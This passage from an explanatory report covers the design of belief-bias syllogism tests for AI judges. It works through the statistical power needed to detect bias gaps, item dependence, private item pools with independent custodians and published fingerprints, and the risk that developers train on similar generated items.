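Suppose a judge is right about 90% of the time on 500 congruent and 500 incongruent items. The standard error of its gap is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for 80% power), or 5.3 points, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result at the usual 5% level. Comparing the gaps on two pools of this size, such as a published and a fresh one, multiplies the standard error by √2, so the true difference between the gaps has to be about 7.5 points.

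| Items of each kind, per pool | Detectable gap | Detectable difference between two pools |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.9 points | 16.8 points |
| 500 | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |

One thousand items are enough to show that a judge has a moderate bias, but often too few to show that a leak has hidden it. If a judge's true gap is 10 points, the comparison is unlikely to detect a leak unless the leak supplied at least three-quarters of the published labels.

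The calculation assumes that the items are independent, and generated items often aren't. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions come from 100 originals, which is why Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates instead of single questions. With syllogisms, the tester can remove part of the problem by using each form equally often with believable and unbelievable conclusions. A form that is hard for the judge then lowers the scores for both.

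Some dependence will remain, because belief may affect some groups of related items more than others. Suppose each set of 500 consists of 50 groups of ten, and the remaining correlation within groups is 0.1. Each set is then equivalent to 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 263, independent items, and the detectable gap rises from 5.3 points to 7.3. Writing items about new subjects helps more than rewording existing ones.

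### Checking a secret test

Outsiders can't inspect a private pool for wrong labels, badly chosen conclusions or items that favour one developer. One answer is to give the pool to an independent custodian. Wohnig and colleagues suggest existing bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, or MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Cruz and Aji would also bar question writers from entering models in the same round.

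A custodian's assurances about a private item pool can be wrong. FairTest, a group critical of standardised exams, says in *ETS and Test Cheating* that ETS told the New York State Senate it was using many question pools at once when it was not yet doing so.

The custodian publishes a fingerprint of the file before the test and the file itself afterwards, so anyone can check that the two match. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code.

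Publishing a separate fingerprint for each syllogism would let others identify the secret items. With 5,000 possible class names, 256 forms and standard wording, there are only about 32 trillion candidates, and a modern graphics card could calculate all their fingerprints within hours. Cruz and Aji recommend publishing a single fingerprint of an encrypted archive, which avoids this problem.

The fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file, but it doesn't show that the judges received those items. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a stronger arrangement in which outside auditors examine the test and its owner then proves cryptographically that the evaluation used that test. Neither method shows that the items are good or that nobody leaked them.

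Publishing retired items, their answers and the judges' responses lets anyone look for mistakes. But later models may train on the published items, so repeating the test on a new judge would no longer be a clean replication. Repeating it on the old judge may also be impossible. Cruz and Aji, whose whole procedure is still a proposal, point out that a model behind a company's interface can change without notice. They recommend reporting results from such models separately from those of open models that the organisers run themselves.

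### New words and old forms

A private pool doesn't stop developers from training on similar items, especially if the tester publishes the program that generates them. Saparov and He themselves suggest using PrOntoQA for training. In a hypothetical case from *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a model that has seen three problems of some kind may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. The gains on unseen murder mysteries in the Olmo 3 experiments may be an example of such pattern completion.

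The tester could keep the generator secret until they retire the pool, but this protects little more than the choice of subjects and wording, because Shaikh and colleagues' generator already covers every syllogistic form.

Longer arguments offer more variety. A chain of *n* premises can take 4^(*n*+1) × 2^*n* forms, which gives 256 for two premises, 2,048 for three and 16,384 for four. A developer is less likely to have covered all the longer forms in training. But a judge can work through a valid chain two premises at a time, so longer chains may not require a new skill. The fine-tuned LLaMA model, for example, solved most of the longer chains.

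Longer arguments also cause errors unrelated to belief, so a tester who uses them should include versions with nonsense words to measure those errors separately. Putting the arguments into ordinary prose, as in the flooded-houses example, changes the task more and may make the test harder to recognise, which isn't possible just by keeping the items private.
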